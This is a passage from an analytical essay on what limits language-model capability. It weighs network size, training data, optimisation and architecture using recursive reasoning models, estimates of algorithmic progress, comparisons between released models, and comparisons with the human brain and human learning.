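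HRM also isn't given a puzzle's example pairs when it answers. Its input is only the new grid and a code number for the puzzle. It has to learn the rule beforehand, by gradient descent on the puzzle's examples, which are labelled with that number. This training doesn't reveal the answer to the new grid. But a language model that first receives the examples in its input has to infer the rule without such training, so comparing the two scores isn't a fair comparison of the architectures.

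*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network and reduced the total to seven million weights. In the paper's tables, TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM.

Much of TRM's score also comes from the procedure around the network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) studied a public version that scored 40% when it voted over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. That version scored 29.25% with a single copy and solved nothing when given the wrong code numbers. The network reached 38.25% after its first cycle of internal updates, and later cycles added only about two points.

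TRM still keeps two internal states, one for its current answer and one for its intermediate reasoning. Later work suggests two states aren't essential either. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses that attribute HRM's gains largely to repetition. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) beat TRM's published ARC-AGI-1 score by 5.4 points with a single state.

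But in Sudoku tests by Glass and colleagues, the simplest single-state design solved more than 99% of the training puzzles and only 52.5% to 57.4% of new ones. Their better version averages the network's outputs over different lengths of time and reads the answer only from the slowly changing averages. They argue that HRM's slow part had helped in the same way, by making it harder for the network to memorise answers. The hierarchy may therefore have been useful for a different reason than the one its designers gave.

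### When an architectural gain is an optimisation gain

If two architectures can both express a good solution but training finds it much more easily in one, switching to that one would look like an architectural gain, even though the other could have performed as well with different weights. One way to test for this is to keep the architecture fixed and change only the training procedure.

TRM's results on difficult Sudokus are a clear example. HRM passes the gradient back through only the last two of its repeated steps, to save memory. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM this way, it solved 56.5% of new puzzles. When the gradient passed back through a full cycle of seven steps, it solved 87.4%. Both versions had five million weights and did the same computation when answering, so the first could have solved as many puzzles as the second with different weights. HRM scored 55.0%, so anyone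 who had tested TRM only with the two-step gradient would have concluded that its simpler architecture brought almost no improvement.

On the standard definition, this may not count as optimisation error, because the network trained with the gradient that took less compute may have fitted its training puzzles well. The single-state network's 99% on its training puzzles shows that a network can do this without doing well on new ones. The better gradient certainly led training to weights that generalise better.

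Schwethelm and colleagues found a related effect in looped language models. Many developers save computation by passing the gradient through only the last few loops. In the paper's experiments, this lowered the loss at a given compute budget but also reduced φ from 0.46 to 0.38, so each repetition became less useful. The architecture was the same, so φ partly measures how well training uses the loops, not only what they can express.

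The same caution applies to a more favourable result, in which adding several parallel residual streams between loops raised φ to 0.65. Schwethelm and colleagues call this a genuine gain in capacity, and their method does separate a better loop from savings elsewhere in training. But φ doesn't show whether the extra streams made better weights possible or only made good weights easier to find.

Other architectural gains may also come largely from easier training. The most valuable change to the small transformer, normalising before each part of a layer, is popular mainly because it makes training more stable. The hybrid's advantage appeared in the data term, not the size term. Volkova and colleagues had found the effect of changing the optimiser in the data term and the effect of changing the architecture in the size term. The hybrid's result is only suggestive, since the theory of inexpressible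 skills also predicts a smaller data term.

Comparisons of architectures can depend on when training stops. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a recurrent transformer with 27 million weights solved 34.4% of 500 unseen Sudokus after two epochs and only 9.6% after six. If researchers had tested only the later version, they would have greatly underestimated what the architecture could do.

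Easier training probably doesn't explain all of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The LSTM's fixed memory held only a few hundred numbers in these experiments, so a transformer of the same size can probably express useful functions that the LSTM can't. The optimiser results weakly support this, because changing from SGD to AdamW reduced the compute needed by a constant factor, whereas changing from the LSTM to the transformer reduced it by a factor that grew with compute.

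Distilling a transformer into an LSTM with the same number of weights would be a more direct test, but Gundlach and colleagues did not try this. If the LSTM improved a great deal, part of the gap would have come from training. A failure would be less informative, because training might again have failed to find the good weights, as it did for many of the student networks in Stanton and colleagues' experiments.

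## The record of released models

Comparing released models can help test whether size limits capability. If a newer model does better than an older one with more weights, the older model's size was probably not what limited its performance. A larger network can usually compute the same function as a smaller one, so some setting of the older model's weights should have performed at least as well. This reasoning holds only if the two networks have similar architectures, the test allows both the same number of steps, and the test questions were in neither model's training data.

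The examples in the table come from Epoch AI, *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in the third row, is an average of ten benchmarks.

| Older model | Newer model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | gpt-oss-20b, about 20 billion | Newer model much better on MMLU, with the same training compute |
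| Mistral-7B, 7 billion | MiniCPM, 2.4 billion, four months later | Newer model as good or better |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | EXAONE 4.0, 1.2 billion, a year later | Both score at least 25 on the index |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Qwen3, 30 billion, seven and a half months later | Newer model better, with about a tenth of the training compute |

The third comparison is hard to believe. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, scores 21.5 on the same index, so a network with 1.2 billion weights appears to outperform it. Some of the index's scores for older models are estimates of unknown origin, and a commenter who noticed the EXAONE result could not explain it. But the general pattern doesn't depend on one model. Li (2026) estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the number of weights needed for a given level of performance fell about tenfold in three years, with a seven-billion-weight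 model of 2026 matching a 70-billion-weight model of 2023 on MMLU.

### How fast the requirements have fallen

Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the source of the 22,000-fold figure for 2012 to 2023, implies that the training compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The analysis covered only text prediction. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reports that the analysis did not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which developers can tune models to perform.

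A later estimate uses benchmarks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models approach full marks, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models with

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because each benchmark shares some models with others, the fit can compare models that never took the same test.

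They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The central estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which means the compute needed falls about sixfold each year.

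The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Llama. Using the first generation alone would give an estimated saving of fivefold, the second fourfold and the third 20-fold. When statistical error is also included, the estimates range from no saving to 50-fold.

Scher, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell among models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis index, he identified the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. He then fitted a line to the falling compute requirement at each level. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the logarithms of the rates gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His overall estimate is 20-fold a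 year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Xiao and colleagues compared models by their number of weights instead of compute. They trained small reference models and estimated how large such a model would have to be to match each released model's test scores. A released model's density is that estimated size divided by its actual size. If a model with four billion weights does as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is three. The "densing law" is the finding that, among 29 base models released since early 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a 12-fold increase a year.

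| What stays fixed | What falls | Central estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on text, 2012–2023 | Training compute | 3-fold |
| Combined benchmark capability | Training compute | 6-fold |
| Score on the Artificial Analysis index, 2023–2025 | Lowest training compute so far | 16-fold or 60-fold |
| Scores on five benchmarks, 2023–2024 | Number of weights | 12-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

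The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Training on worked mathematics problems may greatly improve a benchmark score while hardly changing the loss on ordinary web text, so estimates based on loss leave out much of the gain from better data and post-training.

Scher's figure also reflects catching up. Reproducing an ability is easier once another company has demonstrated it, partly because that company's model can generate training examples. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate is instead based on models that were at the frontier of capability, and excludes those known to be distilled. Scher sees no reason to exclude them, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Including them is reasonable for estimating how soon a rival can copy an ability cheaply, but less helpful for estimating what a developer could have done before the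 stronger model existed.

The densing law can't be converted directly into a saving in compute. Meta trained the first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so at equal size Llama 3 took almost 11 times as much training compute. Its density rose partly because Meta used more compute per weight. Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in density largely to the quantity and quality of the training data.

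Scher's method is sensitive to individual models. The fitted rates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year at different levels of the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after xAI's Grok 3 and reached the same level with far less estimated compute, a gap that a week of progress in algorithms does not explain. Because the method relies on the lowest compute estimates, one that is mistakenly low can also set the trend. When a commenter argued that the results depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, Scher removed both. The median remained 16-fold, and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the estimate too high, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and to use more computation per answer.

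In a review in Epoch AI's newsletter, estimates and their error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, and it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A rate above twofold seems likely because several methods agree on it, but the exact figure is unreliable.

### Whether data or algorithms deserve the credit

Beren Millidge argues for the importance of data by comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. He describes their architectures and training methods as practically identical, yet thinks Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with unlimited text of the kind it was trained on. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's was a larger collection with vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. If his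 description is right, the gap can't be due to the architecture.

Millidge also points to what developers spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of that revenue came from large AI developers. He expects data to account for most of the recent gains, but acknowledges that he has no detailed evidence and calls the essay "theoretically just vibes". He proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new datasets. The later comparison of seven recipes and seven corpora did much the same with small models, and data brought the larger gain.

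Some readers thought a paper by Gundlach and colleagues already supported Millidge's conclusion. One of the paper's co-authors rejected this reading in the discussion of Millidge's essay. The paper measures loss, which may have little to do with performance on useful tasks, and it does not claim that better data accounts for the progress that the algorithms it studied do not explain.

Steven Byrnes, who raised the objection from foresight, reaches a similar view to Millidge's in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He gives architectures and optimisers less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, and attributes much of the rest to data and distillation. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this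 600-fold saving could consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (more efficient software) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the hardware factor has a separate source. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, so the example shows that his account can fit the facts, but not that it is correct. He also says he has no experience training language models.

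Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a higher estimate in 2025, guessing that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its processors' capacity, then buys more processors, and communication between them reduces the figure to 40%. Restoring it to 60% is a 1.5-fold gain. But anyone who already counts the new processors' full capacity as extra compute should not count this gain again as better algorithms.

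The strongest objection to Byrnes's low figure is that it relies heavily on experiments that covered only a few techniques. One commenter listed many others from recent Chinese models, including new forms of attention and better ways to divide work among experts, and credited Muon alone with a twofold gain. Wen and colleagues carefully compared optimisers and found none more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, so the Muon figure looks too high. But the list is a good reason to think the experiments missed something. Byrnes used some of the list when he revised his post, and raised his estimate from between three and five times to about ten times.

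The same commenter offered Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, as evidence of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Gopher matched the scores of two 2023 model families on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that the data might explain this too. Gopher's training collection held 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the other two families' collection. The comparison can't distinguish better data from better training methods, and since the more efficient model was the older one, it doesn't measure progress over time either.

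DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful processors for the largest Llama 3.1. It attributes the saving to a more compact form of attention, a mixture-of-experts design and lower numerical precision in parts of training. DeepSeek-V3 used less compute even though it has more weights, 671 billion compared with the Llama model's 405 billion. The comparison doesn't control for differences in the two models' training data.

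Part of the dispute is about classification. Another commenter argued that synthetic data should count as an algorithmic advance because better algorithms produce it. Similarly, a collection of problems with checkable answers and a reinforcement learning method that can learn from them are each of little use without the other, so the credit can't be divided between them. But none of these improvements consists of adding weights, so their classification doesn't affect the argument about size.

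### What else changed between the models

Distillation is a good reason to discount the achievements of small models as evidence about the cost of training, but not as evidence about how much a small network can hold, because the distilled model answers with its own weights.

Distillation may also explain why running a model with a given ability keeps taking less compute. A commenter objected that inventing distillation should bring only one improvement. Byrnes replied that the teachers keep improving. If a 40-billion-weight student of a new teacher matches a 100-billion-weight student of an old one, the compute needed falls again even though the distillation method hasn't changed. But shrinking a model does not always make it more capable for its size. Xiao and colleagues compared several models that developers had made by distilling larger ones or removing parts of them, and only one was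 denser than its original. They suspect that the others had too little training.

The argument about size also holds if the gains came from longer training. Later developers trained networks similar in size to the early Llama models on ten times as much text and got more capable models, so the early ones could have learned more. This suggests that the amount of data or training limited the older models, not the number of weights.

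Extra computation per answer is a more serious problem for these comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index when it could reason at length before answering, and 41 when it could not. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, which favours recent models. In his comparison of Qwen models, the winning 30-billion-weight model had been trained to reason at length. The old and new models performed very similarly before post-training. The smaller model also cost more to use, because its price per token was about the same and it wrote many more tokens.

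So some of the gain that looks like better use of the weights comes from running the model for more steps. This is not evidence that size limited the older models, since they could have run for more steps too. But they would probably have gained much less from it, because nobody had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. That was a limit of the objective and the data.

Training aimed at benchmarks is the hardest problem to rule out. A small model trained on thousands of questions like those in MMLU may beat GPT-3 on MMLU without being better at much else. Xiao and colleagues excluded post-trained models partly for this reason, but many developers now include similar material in pretraining. Ho and colleagues' 2025 results offer some reassurance, because a single capability number predicted scores on the most widely used benchmarks fairly well. It would predict them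 less well if every company had merely trained its models for particular tests, unless they were all training for the same ones, which is possible.

Better evidence would come from tasks that nobody had trained for. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, a commenter claimed that Claude was improving at *Pokémon* without having trained on it. Millidge, by contrast, thinks the amount of expert-written data developers still need suggests that current systems lack the core learning ability that a generally intelligent system must have. The published scores can't settle the disagreement, because companies rarely disclose what they trained on.

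### Obscure facts still need more weights

Some abilities have not come to fit in smaller models. Li wrote and collected 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a small museum opened. Nobody can work out such an answer by reasoning. An opening year that could plausibly fall anywhere in about 500 years takes around nine bits to specify, and a network must store those bits. If a network stores two bits of knowledge per weight, one with 1.2 billion weights could hold at most about 270 million such dates.

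Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of questions answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did hardly better than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Li measured a rise of 1.6 points a year in 100 models with known release dates (95% interval −0.5 to 4).

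Li concludes that procedures such as reasoning can be compressed but facts can't. This fits the results, although part of the relationship with size may come from how he chose the questions. He dropped any question that a less capable reference model got right and a more capable one got wrong. The training data may also explain the lack of progress. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, because carefully selected data contains fewer of them.

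Even so, the natural experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the opening examples suggest. GPT-3's size did not prevent it from getting a better MMLU score, but size probably does limit how many obscure facts a model can recall without looking them up.

### When the limit is outside the weights

A model's score also depends on its harness, the program that runs it during a test. The harness passes each observation to the model, carries out the model's actions, and controls how much of the earlier history stays in the model's input. Ho and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmark scores often depend heavily on the harness, the wording of the prompt and the amount of computation per answer.

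Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of long puzzles when its harness keeps only the last few moves in the input, and 95% when the harness also keeps a summary of the earlier moves. The weights are the same in both tests, so the difference comes from how the harness manages the input. Someone who saw only the first score might wrongly blame all 40 missing points on the architecture, the optimiser or the training data. Comparisons between old and new models have the same weakness, because many published scores come from different harnesses.

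Such a gap could still reflect a weakness in the weights. An ideal designer might choose weights that made the model repeat its notes with every move, so that it scored almost as well with the first harness as with the second. The weights would then be the limit under the first harness but not under the second, and the two scores would not identify a single limit on the model.

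## Comparison with the human brain and human learning

Released models have become more capable at a given size, but their record does not show how far this can go. The human brain is the only known system that meets the standard of general intelligence used here, so it is the obvious basis for estimating how large such a network must be and how much data it needs.

### How much information a weight holds

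In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much knowledge neural networks could store by training them on invented biographies. Each person had random details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained. Networks stored about two bits per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per weight when it appeared 100 times.

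Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead used random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how much better than chance the networks could predict them afterwards. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a network with GPT-3's 175 billion weights, the two figures give

175 billion × 2 bits = 350 billion bits, or 44 GB

175 billion × 3.6 bits = 630 billion bits, or 79 GB

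The weights, at 16 bits each, take up 350 GB. Trained networks therefore seem to use between an eighth and a quarter of their raw storage.

These figures describe weights that gradient descent found, so they don't limit what an ideal designer could store. Showing each fact more often doubled the amount stored without any change to the architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li could also round the weights to eight bits after training with almost no loss of knowledge, so half of the bits had stored almost none. A designer could try to use those spare bits, but the network would need some of its weights to read them, and rounding errors in its arithmetic would obscure the least significant ones. The true maximum is below 16 bits per weight by an unknown amount.

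Both experiments also used random material, which can't be compressed. They provide little evidence about how much space a skill needs, since a few rules can cover an enormous number of cases, as in addition.

### Estimates of the brain's size

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits in 0.75 GB. The human brain is usually estimated to have around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. In 2015 Bartol and colleagues estimated from the range of synapse sizes in a rat's hippocampus that each synapse could store about 4.7 bits. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains only about a billion bits.

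| What is stored | Size |
|---|---|
| An adult's memories, on Landauer's estimate | 0.125 GB |
| Human genome | 0.75 GB |
| 175 billion weights, at 2 bits each | 44 GB |
| 175 billion weights, at 3.6 bits each | 79 GB |
| 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each | 350 GB |
| 100 trillion synapses, at 4.7 bits each | 59,000 GB |

The genome describes how to build a learner, but living cells must carry out its instructions, and the learner then needs years of experience. The designer of a network with fixed weights would have to supply the results of that experience as well as the information in the genome. Landauer's experiments tested what people could recall or recognise, so his figure may leave out much of what it takes to see, move or judge a situation. If it did cover everything a person learns, the genome and the memories together would come to 0.875 GB, which 3.5 billion weights could hold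 at two bits each.

The last row of the table would need about 235 trillion weights at two bits each, but this measures capacity, and a brain may leave most of its capacity unused. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (first written in 2024), gwern points out that children can lose half of their cortex in surgery and still develop remarkably well, and that ravens and parrots are strikingly intelligent despite having very small brains. Language models also recall far more facts than any person, with far fewer weights than a brain has synapses. On the other hand, a synapse's behaviour may take several numbers to describe, and which neurons are connected also carries information.

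Comparison with the brain gives a range from a few billion weights to a few hundred trillion, which is too wide to determine the size at which good weights become as likely as not. A network of 32 billion weights is within this range, nearer the bottom.

### How much the brain computes

A network must also be able to use what it stores in a reasonable time. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating the brain's computation. Most gave between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. Steven Byrnes puts the requirement at about 10¹⁴ and guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough, even for training from scratch.

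A transformer needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a 32-billion-weight network uses about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to write a million tokens. A brain does that much in 64 seconds by Carlsmith's figure and in about 11 minutes by Byrnes's. At Byrnes's rate, a 40-hour week corresponds to 225 million tokens, so the thought experiment's suggested allowance of a million tokens per problem looks small for work that takes a skilled person a week.

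This comparison assumes that the network must do as much arithmetic as the brain. It might need much less, because the estimates are of how much computation would be enough to match a brain, not the minimum a task requires. A pocket calculator divides long numbers faster than any person, using a tiny fraction of the brain's computation.

### A small core that looks facts up

A generally intelligent network could be smaller if it didn't have to store so many facts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has suggested that developers might strip most of the facts out of a model and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look up the facts it lacks. He has guessed that a billion weights might be enough. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Karpathy distinguishes between a network picking up the knowledge in its training data and becoming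 more intelligent, and thinks the knowledge is often unwanted.

A billion weights at two bits each hold about 0.25 GB, a third of the size of the human genome. Li found that newer models are hardly better at recalling obscure facts than older models of the same size, but much better at reasoning. This fits the idea that facts take up space that reasoning doesn't need.

But facts and reasoning are hard to separate. A chemist reasons with thousands of learned concepts, and someone without them would not know what to look up or what to do with the answer. A model can read about a concept it lacks, but it then has to work out the meaning again on every later pass. The core must therefore contain every idea that has to be available at once. Nobody has measured how many ideas that is, so the figure of a billion weights is a guess.

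### How much language people learn from

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, compares human and machine learning in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by the age of 18. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

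A ratio of a million, the top of that range, would take 200 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens are 50,000 times a person's 200 million. Among models with published figures, Olmo 3 had 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, or 27,500 times as many as a person, and DeepSeek-V4 had 33 trillion, or 165,000 times as many.

Language models and people also learn different things. A language model learns dozens of languages, several kinds of programming, and more law and medicine than any one person, so some of its training data goes towards a breadth of knowledge that people don't have. A fairer comparison would train a network on only as many words as a child encounters and test it on something children learn.

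In BabyLM, a research contest that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by age 12 or 13, or on 10 million in a smaller track. The main tests cover grammar and simple language understanding. In the first year, the best entries scored higher on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on simple text first, but this mostly failed.

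The best entry in 2024 learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanked-out words. In another track, which supplied pictures with the text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline. Scores rose strongly with the amount of computation, partly because entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked, so the organisers limited them to ten passes in 2025.

BabyLM is good evidence that the amount of text a human learns from contains most of what a network needs to learn English grammar, and that existing architectures can learn it. It does not provide evidence that this much text is enough for general intelligence. These small models can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they can't hold a conversation or do homework at a teenager's level.

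### Whether evolution counts as training

People need little data to learn, but this may not rule out data as the limit on AI, because people don't start from nothing. Evolution has shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years, so a fair count of human training data might include the experience of every ancestor.

The first of Patel's two replies is that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. He gives its size as 3 GB, but that counts a full byte for each base pair, which needs only two bits. The true size is about 0.75 GB, which strengthens his argument. Even if each synapse held only one bit, 100 trillion synapses would hold 12,500 GB, and the genome could specify less than 0.01% of that bit by bit. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* uses a similar calculation to conclude that about 99.9% of what people know, counted as the strengths of their synapses,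 comes from their own lives.

This argument rules out inheriting a large store of facts, but not inheriting rules, because a short program can set a very large number of connections if they follow a pattern. Foals can walk within hours of birth, so their genes must supply something close to a finished skill. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that, within minutes of birth, babies prefer blobs arranged like a face to other patterns. Mowshowitz also objects that evolution provides a lot of knowledge in remarkably few bits.

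Such built-in expectations could save a lot of learning. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple platform game, then redrew it so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked familiar. With the main visual cues hidden, people took over 20 minutes, up from under two. Removing most of these cues had little effect on a reinforcement learning agent, because it had never used them. But the players were adults, so the experiment can't show how much of their advantage came from genes and how much from experience.

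Patel's second reply, which doesn't depend on the genome, is that if pretraining only makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should then learn new skills with as little training as an adult needs. In practice, he says, developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. He adds that reinforcement learning may use hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice.

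He concludes that evolution found good settings for learning rather than the knowledge itself. One version of this view, which he credits to the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, is that evolution's most important discovery was the brain's loss functions, the signals that determine what it improves. If so, evolution is more like designing a model's architecture, optimiser and objective than like pretraining. The human advantage would then come mostly from a better training recipe.

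### Senses and feedback

Another objection is that people receive far more than words. Patel estimates that counting sights, sounds and other sensations would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The raw sensory data is larger still, and by some estimates exceeds the text used to train a frontier model.

But most of that flow is repetition. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour receives an immense number of visual signals and learns almost nothing from most of them. Patel and gwern also both point to people born blind or deaf, whose general intelligence is often normal. A deaf person who learns language through signing and reading takes in even fewer words than Patel's 200 million.

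This is strong evidence that the quantity of sensory data doesn't explain the gap. It is weaker evidence that text alone could be enough, because blind and deaf people still touch things, move around, and learn what effects their actions have.

People may need fewer examples than language models because they choose what to learn and get feedback on their own mistakes. A child who wonders what a word means can ask, whereas pretraining presents text in an order that doesn't depend on what the network has failed to learn. In theory, choosing the right examples can greatly reduce the number needed. In the game of twenty questions, for example, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one object among a million, while guessing objects at random would take about half a million tries on average.

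Gwern doubts that children are so good at choosing what to learn from. He says they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random, when an adult would learn much faster by planning. He also points out that training on robot data has so far helped little with other tasks, while language models have helped robots a lot. These observations are evidence against the idea that children follow a near-optimal strategy, but children may still get a more modest benefit from correction. Language models also get this benefit from reinforcement learning, though only with many attempts.

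### Which kind of learning to compare

In his reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, O'Neill accepts the gap but argues that it measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining is slow and happens once. The finished model can then learn much faster from examples or instructions in its input, without changing its weights. If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, this faster learning corresponds to an adult picking up a new task.

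Models do much better on that comparison. After reading the documentation of an unfamiliar software library once, a model can often use the library correctly, which makes it about as quick as a person. Whether this counts as learning is disputed. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it meets the mathematical definition, but that the model does not explicitly encode what it observes and relies on its prior knowledge and the examples it is given.

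The two comparisons also cover different kinds of skill. Learning from the input works well for a new notation or a local convention, but the model loses what it learned when the input is removed. Patel's examples are skills that take a person months to learn, such as drafting a merger document or editing to a professional standard. A page of instructions doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model these skills, since developers spend billions of dollars on expert examples. O'Neill's distinction therefore removes much of the gap for quick adaptation but not for deeper expertise.

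Data may still limit present models. A model can be short of data partly because its training gets too little from each token, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments with 200 million tokens. The human example supports the claim that far less data can suffice, but it doesn't show what to change in the models or their training.

### Whether a much larger network would learn from less

Size is the simplest candidate. Larger networks get more from each token, and a brain has far more synapses than any known language model has weights. Patel tests this with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which adds a size term, A/Nᵅ, and a data term, B/Dᵝ, to the minimum loss. When a developer divides compute between the two as well as possible, the size term equals β/α times the data term. Unlimited weights would remove the size term, and the data term could then grow to fill the space without raising the loss.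 The amount of data could fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

which is 8.5 with the constants of 2022 and 7 with the 2024 refit. Patel gives about 10.

The saving is larger for a model trained on unusually many tokens for its size. With the refitted constants, a network like Olmo 3 would need about 27 times less text if its size were unlimited. It would still need 200 billion tokens, a thousand times what a person gets. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

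But the formula comes from networks trained in the ordinary way, and nobody has checked it for enormous networks trained on very little text. Gwern thinks a different kind of learning would appear in those networks. He suggests training networks of more than 10 trillion weights, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of varied and heavily filtered text. The step size would repeatedly rise to very high values and fall again.

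Gwern reasons that ordinary training settles into the nearest good solution, which relies heavily on memorised details and shortcuts. Memorised details need precise weights, so large steps should keep destroying them, while a general rule works over a wider range of weights and should survive. A very large network should also have more routes from one solution to another. He calls the resulting jumps "catapulting" and compares them with grokking, the sudden improvement also seen in the small adders. He expects such a model to look poor until late in training and to remember little of its text, much as people remember little of what they read.

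According to the proposal, capability is limited by the training procedure and the size of the network rather than by a shortage of text. Testing the idea would not take much compute by the standards of recent training runs. One pass through 130 million tokens with 10 trillion weights would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations, a fortieth of the compute used for GPT-3, although the method would probably need many passes.

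Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and the evidence for it is thin. Almost nobody has trained networks of this size in this way. Kim and colleagues' success with larger networks and very strong weight decay gives it some support, but their best predicted gain was about fivefold, and gwern suspects that weight decay alone won't be enough. The idea might also be impossible to disprove, because its supporters could always say that a failed run had stopped too early. To avoid this, gwern suggests a small test in which researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and look for a training schedule that makes errors on them fall faster as training increases, even if it does worse on easy ones.

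### Learning to predict consequences

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI because of what they learn to predict. His alternative, as the article in Transformer describes it, is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A language model has to predict each token, and a video generator has to predict each pixel. A JEPA network first turns its input into a more abstract summary, then predicts the summary of what comes next. It can therefore leave out the exact position of every leaf on a tree and predict where a car is going.

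LeCun wants to combine this with a second system that acts, observes the results and learns from them. Together they would form a world model, which can predict the likely consequences of an action. The objection from foresight is that transformers lack this ability. An agent with a good world model can practise in simulation, so it should need fewer real attempts. In one demonstration, a robot controlled by Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects that it had not seen before.

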